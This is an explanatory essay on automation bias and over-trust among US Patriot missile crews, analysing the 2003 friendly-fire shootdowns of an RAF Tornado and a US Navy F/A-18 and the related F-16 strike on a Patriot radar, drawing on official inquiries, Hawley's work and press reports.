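# Automation Bias and Over-Trust Among Military Operators of Automated Weapons: The Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns of 2003

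## The Patriot system, its crew and what automation bias means

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. In early April, Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Both times the Patriot software had reported an incoming missile that did not exist. It reported an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, before the Tornado was shot down, and a tactical (short-range) ballistic missile before the F/A-18 was. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2007) counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so these two made up 18 per cent of them.

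Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, attributed them partly to automation bias, which means making errors because one relies on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Whether that label fits depends on what the crew could see, how long they had, who else could have stopped the launch, and how much of the decision the machine had already made.

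### From radar contact to intercept

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 as a defence against aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which has been its main job since the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot's role in Iraq in 2003 was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, with a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft there.

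A Patriot battery (the Army also says "fire unit") has one radar, a generator truck, antenna masts, eight launchers and an engagement control station. The station is a shielded, truck-mounted shelter that houses the weapons control computer and the crew's consoles. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while a tactical control assistant helps with information about the targets and fires the missile. Both rely entirely on consoles and radio to know what is in the sky.

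An engagement starts with the radar, which searches only a sector in front of it. The crew's influence at this stage depends mostly on earlier choices about which way the radar faces and what it searches for. Setting it to search for ballistic missiles shortens the range at which it detects aircraft. When the radar detects something, the computer opens a *track*, a running record of the object's position, speed and path. The crew sees the track as a symbol on a map display and can examine the data behind it.

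The next step is *classification*, in which the software decides what kind of object the track is. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the RAF inquiry, describes how the computer classifies hostile missiles by comparing the track's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that programmers have loaded in advance. The crew sees the result as a type of symbol. The software may reclassify the object if it turns, slows or levels off, so a crew that has time can gather evidence by waiting. A *false track* corresponds to no real object of the kind displayed, but it can look just like a true one on the screen.

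The battery also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Of the five IFF modes, the two relevant here are Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile. A missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly jet whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's probably had. A battery also cannot use a mode if its codes were never loaded.

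The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq and noted that training exercises had already shown the same weakness. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units, so batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If IFF failed only once in every hundred thousand observations, a million observations would still produce ten failures.

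The computer and crew then identify the object as friendly, unknown or hostile, shown on the console in green, amber or red. Identification (whose the object is) is separate from classification (what it is), but classifying an object as a missile nearly settles both, since friendly forces have no reason to aim an anti-radiation or ballistic missile at a Patriot site. An aircraft could belong to anyone, so misclassifying it as a missile can lead the computer and crew to skip the question of whose it is.

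The crew then orders a launch, or the computer starts one automatically. The time available to decide varies with the target; the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. After the decision, most of the process is automatic. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, describes the sequence. The computer sends a launch command to a chosen launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and a two-way data link steers it close to the target. The missile's own seeker then acquires the target while the radar continues to illuminate it. The older PAC-2 missile explodes near the target, while the newer PAC-3 hits it directly. Because the PAC-3's seeker searches for an object near the predicted meeting point, a missile fired at a false track may home in on a real aircraft. The crew can still abort while the missile is in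 flight, but they have only a few seconds to find a reason to do so.

### Who has authority to fire

A battery normally fights as part of a battalion. The battalion's equivalent of the engagement control station is the information and coordination central, another truck-mounted shelter with two consoles, where a tactical director and an assistant monitor the status of all the battalion's batteries. Data and voice links connect it to the batteries and, usually through a brigade, to an Air Force control centre. These links are important because a single battery's radar covers one sector from one place, while the battalion can draw on other radars and on information about which friendly aircraft are due to return.

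Patriot crews are soldiers, but their authority to fire at aircraft comes from the air commander. In 2003 a land headquarters in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's Patriot units, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. The U.S. Army's field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes two ways for the air commander to exercise that control. Under procedural control, the commander issues rules of engagement (orders on when and against what a unit may fire), airspace orders and criteria for self-defence in advance. Under positive control, the commander's staff direct fire in real time, by data link or voice.

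Even under live control, a controller may not approve each shot. The manual recommends "management by exception", in which controllers step in only to stop prohibited engagements. It also calls for tight central control over Patriot whenever friendly air forces dominate the sky, to keep batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft. Friendly air forces clearly had that dominance over Iraq.

The rules in 2003 let a battery fire in self-defence on its own authority, because a battery under attack from an anti-radiation missile has no time to ask permission. The software's classification of a track therefore also determined who could decide to fire. If the computer classified a track as an aircraft, a battery assigned to missile defence needed an order from above before it could shoot. If the computer classified the same track as an anti-radiation missile heading for the radar, the two operators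 in the truck could decide on their own, even though this was the classification that most needed a second opinion.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In *semi-automatic mode* the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in *automatic mode* it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew sees much the same display in both. Launchers on standby cannot fire in either mode, but returning them to ready in automatic mode lets any pending engagement go ahead.

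Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, treats the two modes as almost different weapons. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and he describes the semi-automatic version as a modest step beyond the Army's earlier Hawk missile system. The computer gave more help, but an operator still made the decisions. Hawley once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the automatic version's control logic came from, and the engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Hawley's memory of one conversation is weak evidence of the logic's origin, but comparing the two systems' jobs is useful even if the engineer was wrong.

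Safeguard was built to intercept warheads at the edge of space in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Automating it made sense because nothing friendly would be up there, the warheads would arrive within minutes, and a wasted interceptor would matter little. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, drones, returning strike aircraft and radar clutter, where tracks are far more ambiguous and a mistake can kill friendly forces. Hawley calls the automatic logic "brittle" in this setting because it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He also complains that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

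The Army knew some of this when it first fielded Patriot, and its guidance then was not to use automatic mode. By 1997 the Army was instructing units in its manual to "fight in the automatic TBM [tactical ballistic missile] engagement mode", reasoning that an operator has very little time left to decide anything once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The two instructions don't quite contradict each other, because the early warnings were about aircraft and the later advice was about missiles. Hawley himself accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complicated for a human to run step by step.

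The results against real missiles support his view. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003, with eight successes and one probable success, under an operating protocol that it called "largely automatic". The board did not think the protocol suited the other air traffic. The software and training were designed for heavy missile attacks, but the crews faced nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile.

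Restricting automatic mode to ballistic missiles protects friendly aircraft only as well as the software can tell the two apart. If the software classifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the system can still engage it automatically. It can also engage a false missile track that happens to have a friendly aircraft nearby.

Engineers call the crew's role in automatic mode *supervisory control*, in which the machine runs the process and a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. This is also called being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the human makes all or most of the decisions. According to Hawley, Patriot crews moved gradually from in the loop to on the loop over 25 years, as designers added automation to cope with harder threats, and nobody redesigned the crew's job to match. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says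 that nobody ever defined the phrase clearly, and that developers felt able to satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Operators can also end up merely supervising the system in semi-automatic mode. If the officer authorises every engagement the computer proposes, the human decision is still formally required but adds nothing. This routine approval may be the most common form of automation bias. The mode setting therefore does not show how much judgement went into a launch, and the fact that a human pressed the button does not rule out automation bias.

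### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Accounts of the Tornado's loss often describe the battery as operating "autonomously". The Ministry of Defence used the word to mean that the battery had limited contact with its headquarters, not that the system fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to the ministry's summary, the crew launched the missile, but the summary does not establish which engagement mode they were using.

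Press reports had already led readers towards the other meaning of "autonomous". In April 2003 the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, reported that Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, expected investigators to look hard at Patriot's automated engagement mode. A year later Flight International (2004) wrote that the Tornado's battery had been "operating in autonomous mode" because it lacked communications equipment. That reason was correct, but the word "mode" made a supply problem look like a console setting. Another report, on FlightGlobal, went further and said the autonomous mode caused the software to misclassify the Tornado.

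A battery's computer classifies tracks by the criteria it holds, and those criteria do not change when the link to headquarters goes down, so isolation does not by itself explain a wrong classification. Isolation did deprive the crew of the wider air picture that might have led them to doubt the label, and it may also have made it harder for the battery to obtain its Mode 1 codes. Isolation and automatic operation are separate problems, since an isolated battery can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human deciding every shot, and a fully connected one can run in automatic mode. The two batteries fail differently, and the first needs more radios while the second needs some change to the software, the switch or the crew's training.

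Hawley uses "autonomy" only for a system that runs entirely without human guidance or any chance for humans to intervene. He calls Patriot "near-autonomous" because an operator can halt it even in automatic mode.

### Bias, complacency, trust and reliance

An invented example makes the psychological terms easier to keep apart. A Patriot battery is in semi-automatic mode on a quiet night when a symbol appears for an anti-radiation missile heading towards the radar. The speed readout is much too low for such a missile, and the tactical control officer has a minute to decide and can reach the battalion by radio. She authorises the launch based on the symbol, and the object turns out to be a friendly jet.

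She has made a *commission error*, which means she acted on wrong automated advice. She also showed automation bias, because she relied on the symbol instead of checking the speed and calling the battalion. If she had done both and found that everything agreed with the symbol, she would still have shot down the jet and made the same commission error. But she would not have shown automation bias, because she would have weighed the evidence, even though it was misleading. To show bias, one must therefore show that better evidence, or the time to get it, was within reach, as well as that the operator fired wrongly on a machine's advice.

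The opposite failure is an *omission error*, failing to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, the officer might do nothing about a real incoming missile because her own screen is clear, even though the battalion has just relayed a launch warning by voice. The bias is the same, since she has again relied on the display alone, but this time the missile hits her own side.

*Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working properly. If our officer had stopped comparing her tracks with the battalion's picture because they always matched, that would be complacency, and it would have begun hours before she had to make a decision. Complacency affects how closely operators monitor the system throughout a shift, while automation bias affects how they weigh evidence when making a decision. Complacency makes bias more likely, but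 the two can occur separately. For example, an officer may watch the screen intently all night and still believe whatever it shows.

Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust* is the officer's attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is what she does with its output. She might doubt the symbol but fire anyway because the rules allow it and a real missile would kill her crew, or believe it completely but hold fire because the battalion has ordered her to. Investigators can recover reliance from recorded data and the sequence of actions at the console, but they have to infer trust, usually from interviews with people who by then know the outcome.

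The right amount of trust depends on the situation. In a made-up example, the missile label is correct nineteen times in twenty during a heavy missile attack, but only once in twenty on a night when dozens of friendly jets are flying home. An officer who trusts the label highly on both nights is about right during the attack but badly wrong on the other night, which is *over-trust*. If the shock of a mistake then makes her disregard the label during the next attack, that is *under-trust*. *Trust calibration* is how well an operator's trust matches the system's reliability in each situation. An average over a whole war would hide the problem, because the label's reliability can change greatly from one night to the next.

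Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) classifies how people use automation and what goes wrong, and later writers on Patriot adopted its scheme. *Use* means choosing to switch automation on or off, such as moving to automatic mode when intelligence warns of a missile attack. *Misuse* is over-reliance, including poor monitoring and biased decisions, as in the launch on the symbol alone. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, often after false alarms, as when the shaken officer disregards a good warning. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate tasks, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. In the Patriot example, the abuse would have happened years before the officer's shift, when somebody gave the computer most of the engagement and left the crew to deal with whatever it could not handle.

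Hawley based his explanation of the 2003 shootdowns on that scheme. His causal chain starts with "undisciplined automation", his term for what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, continues through training and the assignment of inexperienced crews, and ends with misuse at the console. He uses "automation bias" more loosely than the definition above, to mean any unwarranted over-reliance, so it covers both inattentive crews and attentive crews that trust the system too readily. He also warns against blaming the operators too much, since in his view they had largely done what the Army trained them to do.

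## The shooting down of RAF Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was a Tornado GR4A, a two-seat Royal Air Force combat jet flying from Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, its crew were Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator. A Patriot missile killed them at 0248 local time on 23 March 2003. In London it was still 2348 on 22 March, so accounts give either date.

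The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary of the board's findings in May 2004. The summary is the main official account, but it omits some important details, including the Tornado's speed and whether the Patriot crew tried to call anyone.

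### The night of 22 to 23 March

Before engine start, the ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF transponder and found it working. They tested only the encrypted Mode 4, as procedures then required. ZG710 took off as the second of a pair in a larger coalition package. It attacked anti-aircraft sites near Baghdad (UPI, *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, 2004), and the mission went to plan. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, Main and Williams ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Air traffic control had cleared them to land, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. Main began his descent from 23,000 feet (The Times, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, 2004).

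The Patriot battery had been in Kuwait for about a month. It had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, FlightGlobal reported, and its crew was now watching for more while monitoring up to 50 tracks. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew's display showed the symbol for one heading directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, about 25 km from the battery. Main and Williams died instantly, before either had begun to eject.

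Sources disagree about which type of Patriot missile shot down ZG710. FlightGlobal identified it as a PAC-3, while two British defence scientists, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), called it a "Patriot II". The type makes little difference here, because the radar was tracking a real object that either type could have intercepted.

The Board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Gadsden and Outteridge, who reviewed British friendly-fire inquiries for common causes, noted that each board chose its own method and that Britain had no agreed scheme for categorising root causes. Still, the Board was surer of some factors than of others. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply *would* have prevented the engagement. It thought that a delay in firing would *probably* have led the computer to reclassify the track, and that a fuller air picture was *likely* to have helped. It concluded only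 that better planning *might* have sent the Tornado by another route.

Whether this was automation bias depends on what the crew would have needed to know about each factor and whether they could have known it.

### Broad criteria and permissive rules

Programmers had based Patriot's anti-radiation missile criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria very broad. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria as programmed.

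The crew might have doubted the symbol if they had known how loosely the computer applied the label and how unlikely Iraq was to be firing an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles usually come from aircraft. UPI reported that no Iraqi aircraft were flying and that Patriot held no Iraq-specific data to indicate that an attack of this kind was therefore improbable. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. The crew could not have known that on the third day of the air strikes, but their superiors could have told them beforehand what Iraq had and whether any of it was in the air, and the Army could have narrowed the criteria for the label before the battery deployed.

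According to the ministry's summary, Patriot's criteria for identifying hostile missiles included the lack of an IFF reply. So when the symbol appeared and the track then failed to answer a query, the crew seemed to have two pieces of evidence for a missile, but both depended partly on the same silent transponder. Querying the track again, as The Cove's article says the battery did, would have added almost no evidence. A useful check had to rely on something a broken transponder could not affect, such as the track's speed, its history, or a report from another radar.

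The self-defence rules did not require anyone to make such a check. The Board found them not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then engaged. The software did the classifying, though, and the rules only determined how much evidence the crew needed beyond the label, which was very little. According to The Cove's article, the battery was under "Weapons Tight", an order that permits fire only at targets identified as hostile. The order gave the Tornado no protection because the missile label already amounted to a hostile identification.

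A rule requiring confirmation independent of IFF would have made the crew look for the evidence they lacked, but it would also have slowed their response to a real missile aimed at their radar. The crew had no authority to write such a rule.

### Training and the chance to wait

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, an approach that grew partly out of the 1991 Gulf War. The Board counted this doctrine as a contributory factor, and in discussing it made its most direct criticism of the decision to fire. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Main was coming in to land and would eventually have levelled off or turned, whereas a missile homing on the radar would have kept heading towards it.

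To choose to wait, the crew needed to know that the label could be wrong and might soon change, but their training had not prepared them for that. The Board called them "fully trained", but it found that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Flight International (2004) described the operators as "newly trained", and The Times called them inexperienced. All three descriptions can be true if the crew had recently completed their training and had little operational experience.

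Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but that this information never reached operator training. The crew's ignorance was therefore avoidable, although they could not have corrected it themselves during an engagement.

The Board's finding about delay is weaker than it looks because the ministry did not publish how long the delay would have had to be, and the word "probably" in the finding is consistent with a short or a long wait. If the Tornado was about to level off within twenty or thirty seconds, the Patriot crew could have held fire and still had time to shoot. If its path would not have changed for two minutes, waiting for the computer to correct itself would have meant risking a hit from a real missile.

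### A battery with one way to recognise friends

The crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had full voice and data links. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a better view of the wider operation.

It would have helped the Patriot crew most to know that two Tornados were flying home. The Cove's article reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working. A data link would also have let the crew overlay the official return routes on their radar picture, and a "missile" descending along an approach to an allied airfield, close to an aircraft identifying itself as friendly, should have looked odd.

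Some of this information may have been available without the link. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout, so if the other Tornado was inside the radar's sector, the crew's own screen may have shown a friendly aircraft near the supposed missile. The ministry did not publish the distance between the two jets or describe the rest of the display, so it is hard to judge how much contrary evidence the crew overlooked.

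The Patriot crew could in principle have asked headquarters about the track by voice, but the question and the answer would both have had to pass through another battery within about a minute. A routine warning of returning aircraft, relayed before they came into range, would have been far more practical.

Isolation may also explain why nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode. The Board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. According to McCarthy's (2013) study of the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, the battery depended on Mode 4 as its only source of identification.

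UPI went further and reported that Patriot should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal. That is doubtful, because a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode. The Board's best explanation for the transponder's failure to reply was a power supply failure, and UPI itself described a complete loss of power. The Mode 1 codes would have saved the Tornado only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, which the Board did not establish. The Patriot crew could and should have had the codes, but having them might have made no difference.

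### The fault the aircrew could not see

The Board was much surer about the transponder. It found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission, even though the transponder had passed its ground test. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had also reported no fault. The Board ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not switched the system off, deliberately or by accident. Investigators then discovered that certain power failures might not trigger the cockpit warning. With the switches set correctly and no warning light, Main and Williams had no reason to think anything was wrong.

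The Tornado's crew were also relying on an automated system. Their omission error was not due to automation bias, because they had no better evidence available.

The Patriot crew could not have discovered the IFF fault by themselves, but others may have known about it. According to UPI, radar units that had tracked the strike on Baghdad later reported that the Tornado's IFF had not worked after take-off. If one of them had radioed the aircraft during the flight, Main could have used the existing procedures for returning with a failed IFF. A warning to the battalion could have led the Patriot crew to expect a friendly aircraft that would not respond to IFF interrogation.

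The Tornado was where it was supposed to be, and Main was following the official speed and height procedures for a return to Ali Al Salem. However, those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board blamed a breakdown in planning and communication. Both the air and land headquarters had liaison staff who could have compared the routes with the battery positions before the war began. Knowing the return route would have been valuable to the Patriot crew, and it required no live link because the procedures already existed. The ministry did not publish whether the battery had a copy of the procedures.

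The last of the eight factors was the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF, which the Board found misleading. It is hard to see how they affected this flight, since Main and Williams did not know they were flying without it. Clearer instructions might have made crews in general more suspicious of a transponder that nobody had tested in the air, but the ministry's summary contains only one sentence about the instructions.

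### Self-defence without negligence

US Central Command announced its own conclusions the day the British summary came out. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command attributed Patriot's misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

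The British agreed with the Americans about the Patriot crew's conduct. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules, and the Board also found that the crew had complied with them. The two governments differed over how much to blame on the transponder. Central Command's brief announcement gave it as the reason for the misidentification, whereas the Board listed it alongside Patriot's criteria, rules, doctrine, isolation and missing codes.

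Neither finding establishes whether the crew showed automation bias. An operator can follow every rule and still rely too heavily on a symbol, particularly when the rules require little else. "No negligence" means that the crew met the Army's standard, which the Board thought was inadequate.

### Ten seconds or a minute

The case for bias depends heavily on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Board put this at about one minute. Hawley, who had access to the classified US reports, put it at "less than 10 seconds". In ten seconds an operator can do little more than glance at a readout. A minute is long enough to examine the track's speed and height and perhaps to hold fire for a while, though a call through the relay would still have been risky.

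Hawley gives his figure in a sentence about how little time Patriot crews have against tactical ballistic missiles. He uses the Tornado as his example, although Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. He does not explain the figure, and may have been counting only the last stage of the engagement, or the time the crew took rather than the time they had. The Board's figure of one minute is the better one for the time available, because it refers specifically to this crew's decision and the Board had the witness statements.

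The Cove's article gives a third figure, three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction, but cites no source for it. It also repeats the Board's figure of one minute for the decision. The two figures are compatible because the three minutes include the missile's flight and any time before the crew had to decide.

The Tornado's loss of height gives a rough idea of how long the label had been available. If The Times was right about his starting height, Main had descended about 5,000 feet when the missile hit. According to the Board, the flight profile met the missile criteria as the descent began. Losing that height in three minutes would require an ordinary descent rate of about 1,700 feet a minute, while losing it in one minute would require a steep 5,000 feet a minute. Allowing only ten seconds for the decision and perhaps half a minute for the missile's flight would imply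 about 7,500 feet a minute. The label had therefore probably been available for longer than ten seconds, although the crew may not have noticed it at once.

The Times described the Tornado as 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. Covering that distance in a minute would require a speed of about 1,500 km/h, which is well above the speed of sound and implausible for a jet coming in to land. At 900 km/h, the Tornado would have needed about 100 seconds. An anti-radiation missile would normally be much faster, so the track's speed may have been the best evidence on the console against the missile label. The ministry left out a number needed to determine whether the track was clearly too slow for such a missile.

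### Whether the battery was in automatic mode

Accounts also conflict over whether a person or the system started the launch. *Artificial Stupidity* (2017), a Breaking Defense article that draws on Hawley's work, states that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders put launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode. "Remain" implies that batteries were already using that mode, but Hawley does not say that the battery that shot down the Tornado was using it that night.

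An Army manual written years later provides some indirect support, though it cannot show what this crew did in 2003. Kelsey Atherton pointed out in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that, according to the manual, operators can choose which mode to use against anti-radiation missiles but typically use the automatic one.

In the Board's summary, however, the crew launched the missile, decided whether to engage and could have delayed firing, which fits semi-automatic operation better. This wording is not conclusive, because a crew in automatic mode also makes a decision, in a sense, by letting an engagement go ahead. The accounts may be compatible. Hawley refers elsewhere to batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests a battery could be set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles while an operator still authorised other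 shots. Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so a human may have had to approve the launch even if the battery was, loosely speaking, in automatic.

The Board's account is the best evidence available, and it makes a human launch somewhat more likely than an automatic one. If a person did launch the missile, the crew acted on the system's misidentification of the aircraft. If the system fired by itself, the crew failed to stop it, and there is a stronger case for blaming the design.

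### The Board's recommendations

The ministry published five of the Board's twelve recommendations. The Board called for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and for closer airspace coordination between the people who planned operations and the people who ran them. The RAF's report was to contribute to Britain's wider review of lessons from the war.

The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations. He wanted every aircraft to exchange a live IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would have exposed ZG710's fault early in its flight. He also recommended modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure set off the cockpit warning, and reviewing doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination at the air operations centre. The RAF sped up the introduction of a replacement IFF system. UPI reported that 40 Tornado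 GR4s and 27 Tornado F3 fighters would have it by the end of 2004, and the remaining RAF aircraft by 2007.

Gadsden and Outteridge argued for "identification in depth", a series of separate measures that would still protect an aircraft if one piece of technology or one person failed. The RAF could improve its own transponders and procedures but had no power over Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement or training. On those, the published recommendations were only to send the full report to the two American investigating boards and have British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

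## The F-16 and F/A-18 incidents

The day after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when its pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He took it for an Iraqi radar and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The radar belonged to a US Patriot battery. The missile knocked out the radar but hurt nobody.

The F-16 fired on the Patriot battery on 24 March, though some accounts say the 25th. In the Associated Press report *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003), a Central Command spokesman speaking on Tuesday the 25th said it had happened on Monday, and an unnamed defence official said the same in AFP's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article about software and military accidents, places the incident two days after the Tornado's loss on the 23rd. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also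 puts it two days after the loss, but counts from 22 March, which was still the date in Washington when the Tornado was shot down. The later date probably comes from adding two days to the local date, the 23rd.

*Machine Failing* also says the pilot destroyed the whole battery, which overstates the damage. The spokesman said only that the missile had damaged the radar, and the official cited by AFP said the crew escaped because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. Still, the battery had only one radar and could not fight without it.

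Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the Patriot running automatically so that they could take cover, and that the system misidentified the F-16 as an enemy aircraft. UPI traced this account to a Washington Post report that the crew was sheltering from artillery. If so, nobody was at the console to accept or question the identification, and any over-reliance lay in leaving the system on automatic with friendly jets overhead. It is unclear whether the Patriot was about to fire.

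The pilot's warning was accurate in that a radar had locked on, but he was mistaken about whose it was. Trench Art's article on the incident, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes allied pilots manoeuvring hard and making frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to break their locks. The Air Force insisted that the F-16 pilot had not known he was shooting at a Patriot. If The Times was right that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems, the only such weapon known to have hit a Patriot in the war was American.

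### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, assured his crews that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", UPI reported. According to Hawley, one change commanders made was to have batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before firing.

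A simulated test from the mid-1990s gave some reason to think a pause would help. According to UPI, waiting 60 seconds after acquiring a target cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. But the test involved aircraft, and a crew facing a short-range ballistic missile may not have 60 seconds to wait.

The standby measure also carried a hidden risk. In semi-automatic mode, an officer can ready a launcher and then decide separately whether to fire it, but in automatic mode, readying a launcher while an engagement is pending also fires it.

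Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." His batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and that he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what it meant under pressure.

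White radioed that he could see two missiles. He tried to evade them, but according to UPI they killed him about six seconds after his call. The other F/A-18 returned to the ship.

Central Command's summary, released in December 2004, broadly supports Hawley's account of the order. As NBC News quoted it, the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors were launched, in violation of the procedures for obtaining that status. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) paraphrased this as an order to launch two missiles, which omits the distinction between launch status and an order to launch, to which Hawley attributes the accident.

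The summary fits less well with Hawley's account of what the director intended. It says the centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they decided to shoot. If so, the confusion over modes may have made little difference. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire at White's aircraft or at the missile the staff thought they saw. His version seems more likely, because he knew the people who ran the Army's inquiry and it explains the odd form of the order, but he gives no source for the director's state of mind.

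### How the batteries confirmed one another

According to Central Command's summary, as The Washington Post reported it, one Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

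Each operator had good reason to believe the others. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a fault that misled one could mislead both, and agreement between them was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a fuller account of what the crews saw. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was embedded with the battalion before and early in the invasion, but he had left by 2 April and relied on unnamed Army sources for that night. They told him that the targeted unit, Echo Battery, saw a highly credible missile symbol, unlike any false track it had seen. The display indicated that several batteries were tracking the object, and it put the launch point in Iraq and the impact point on Echo's position. The radars also clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area. The command centre's screen showed the missile symbol and a second, unknown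 object.

The crew could have called up more data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors left before anyone could check. Seconds later the screens showed the target destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

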